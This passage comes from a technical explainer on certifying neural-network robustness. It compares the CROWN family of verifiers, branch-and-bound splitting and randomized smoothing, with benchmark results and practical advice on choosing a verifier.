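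| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 5% | 24% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 32/255 | 0.5% | 12.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |

Without splitting, the new method took 4 to 25 seconds per image on these networks, compared with about 2.5 for alpha-CROWN. Beta-CROWN took more than 100 seconds and still certified fewer images. On nine networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, the gains over SDP-CROWN were smaller, between 2 and 11.5 percentage points. The method can also handle other norms, but these experiments cover only $\ell_2$ and do not show whether it would improve on alpha-CROWN for $\ell_\infty$ balls, where the input set is already a box.

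### Which verifier to use

Plain CROWN is a good first choice if its intermediate bounds fit in memory. If it proves the property, a tighter method is unnecessary. It is most likely to succeed at small radii and on networks with few unstable neurons. CROWN is also practical when a program needs many bounds quickly, for example to search for a certified radius.

If CROWN fails to verify a property and an attack finds no counterexample, the next step is to optimize the slopes, which removed most of the looseness in the example. For an $\ell_2$ ball, affine-image propagation is worth trying before a long search with splitting, at least on ReLU networks similar to those it was tested on.

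Splitting is useful when the optimized bound is close to zero or the problem has only a few inputs. Splitting can take a long time even on networks trained for certification. Kaulen ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, and 5% remained undecided. For a wider network trained at radius $2/255$ on CIFAR-10, 14% remained undecided. If the optimized bound is far below zero and many neurons are unstable, more time for splitting may not help.

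For a network too large for full CROWN, IBP or forward mode can supply the intermediate bounds. If the resulting bounds are too loose, optimizing the slopes or splitting with full CROWN is also infeasible, since both need at least as much memory as full CROWN alone. A statistical method such as randomized smoothing may still work, but its guarantee holds only with high probability and applies to a version of the classifier that averages over random noise.

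The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. Some of these properties allow changes to only one pixel, so they are much easier to prove than robustness over the whole image. On a Tiny ImageNet classifier with 3.6 million parameters, where every pixel could change, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 139 of 200 properties, found counterexamples to 38 and left 23 undecided. The vision Transformers had at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, yet alpha-beta-CROWN left 77 of their 200 properties undecided. In the sentence benchmark, the tools verified a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that takes its input from a language model, but not the language model itself.
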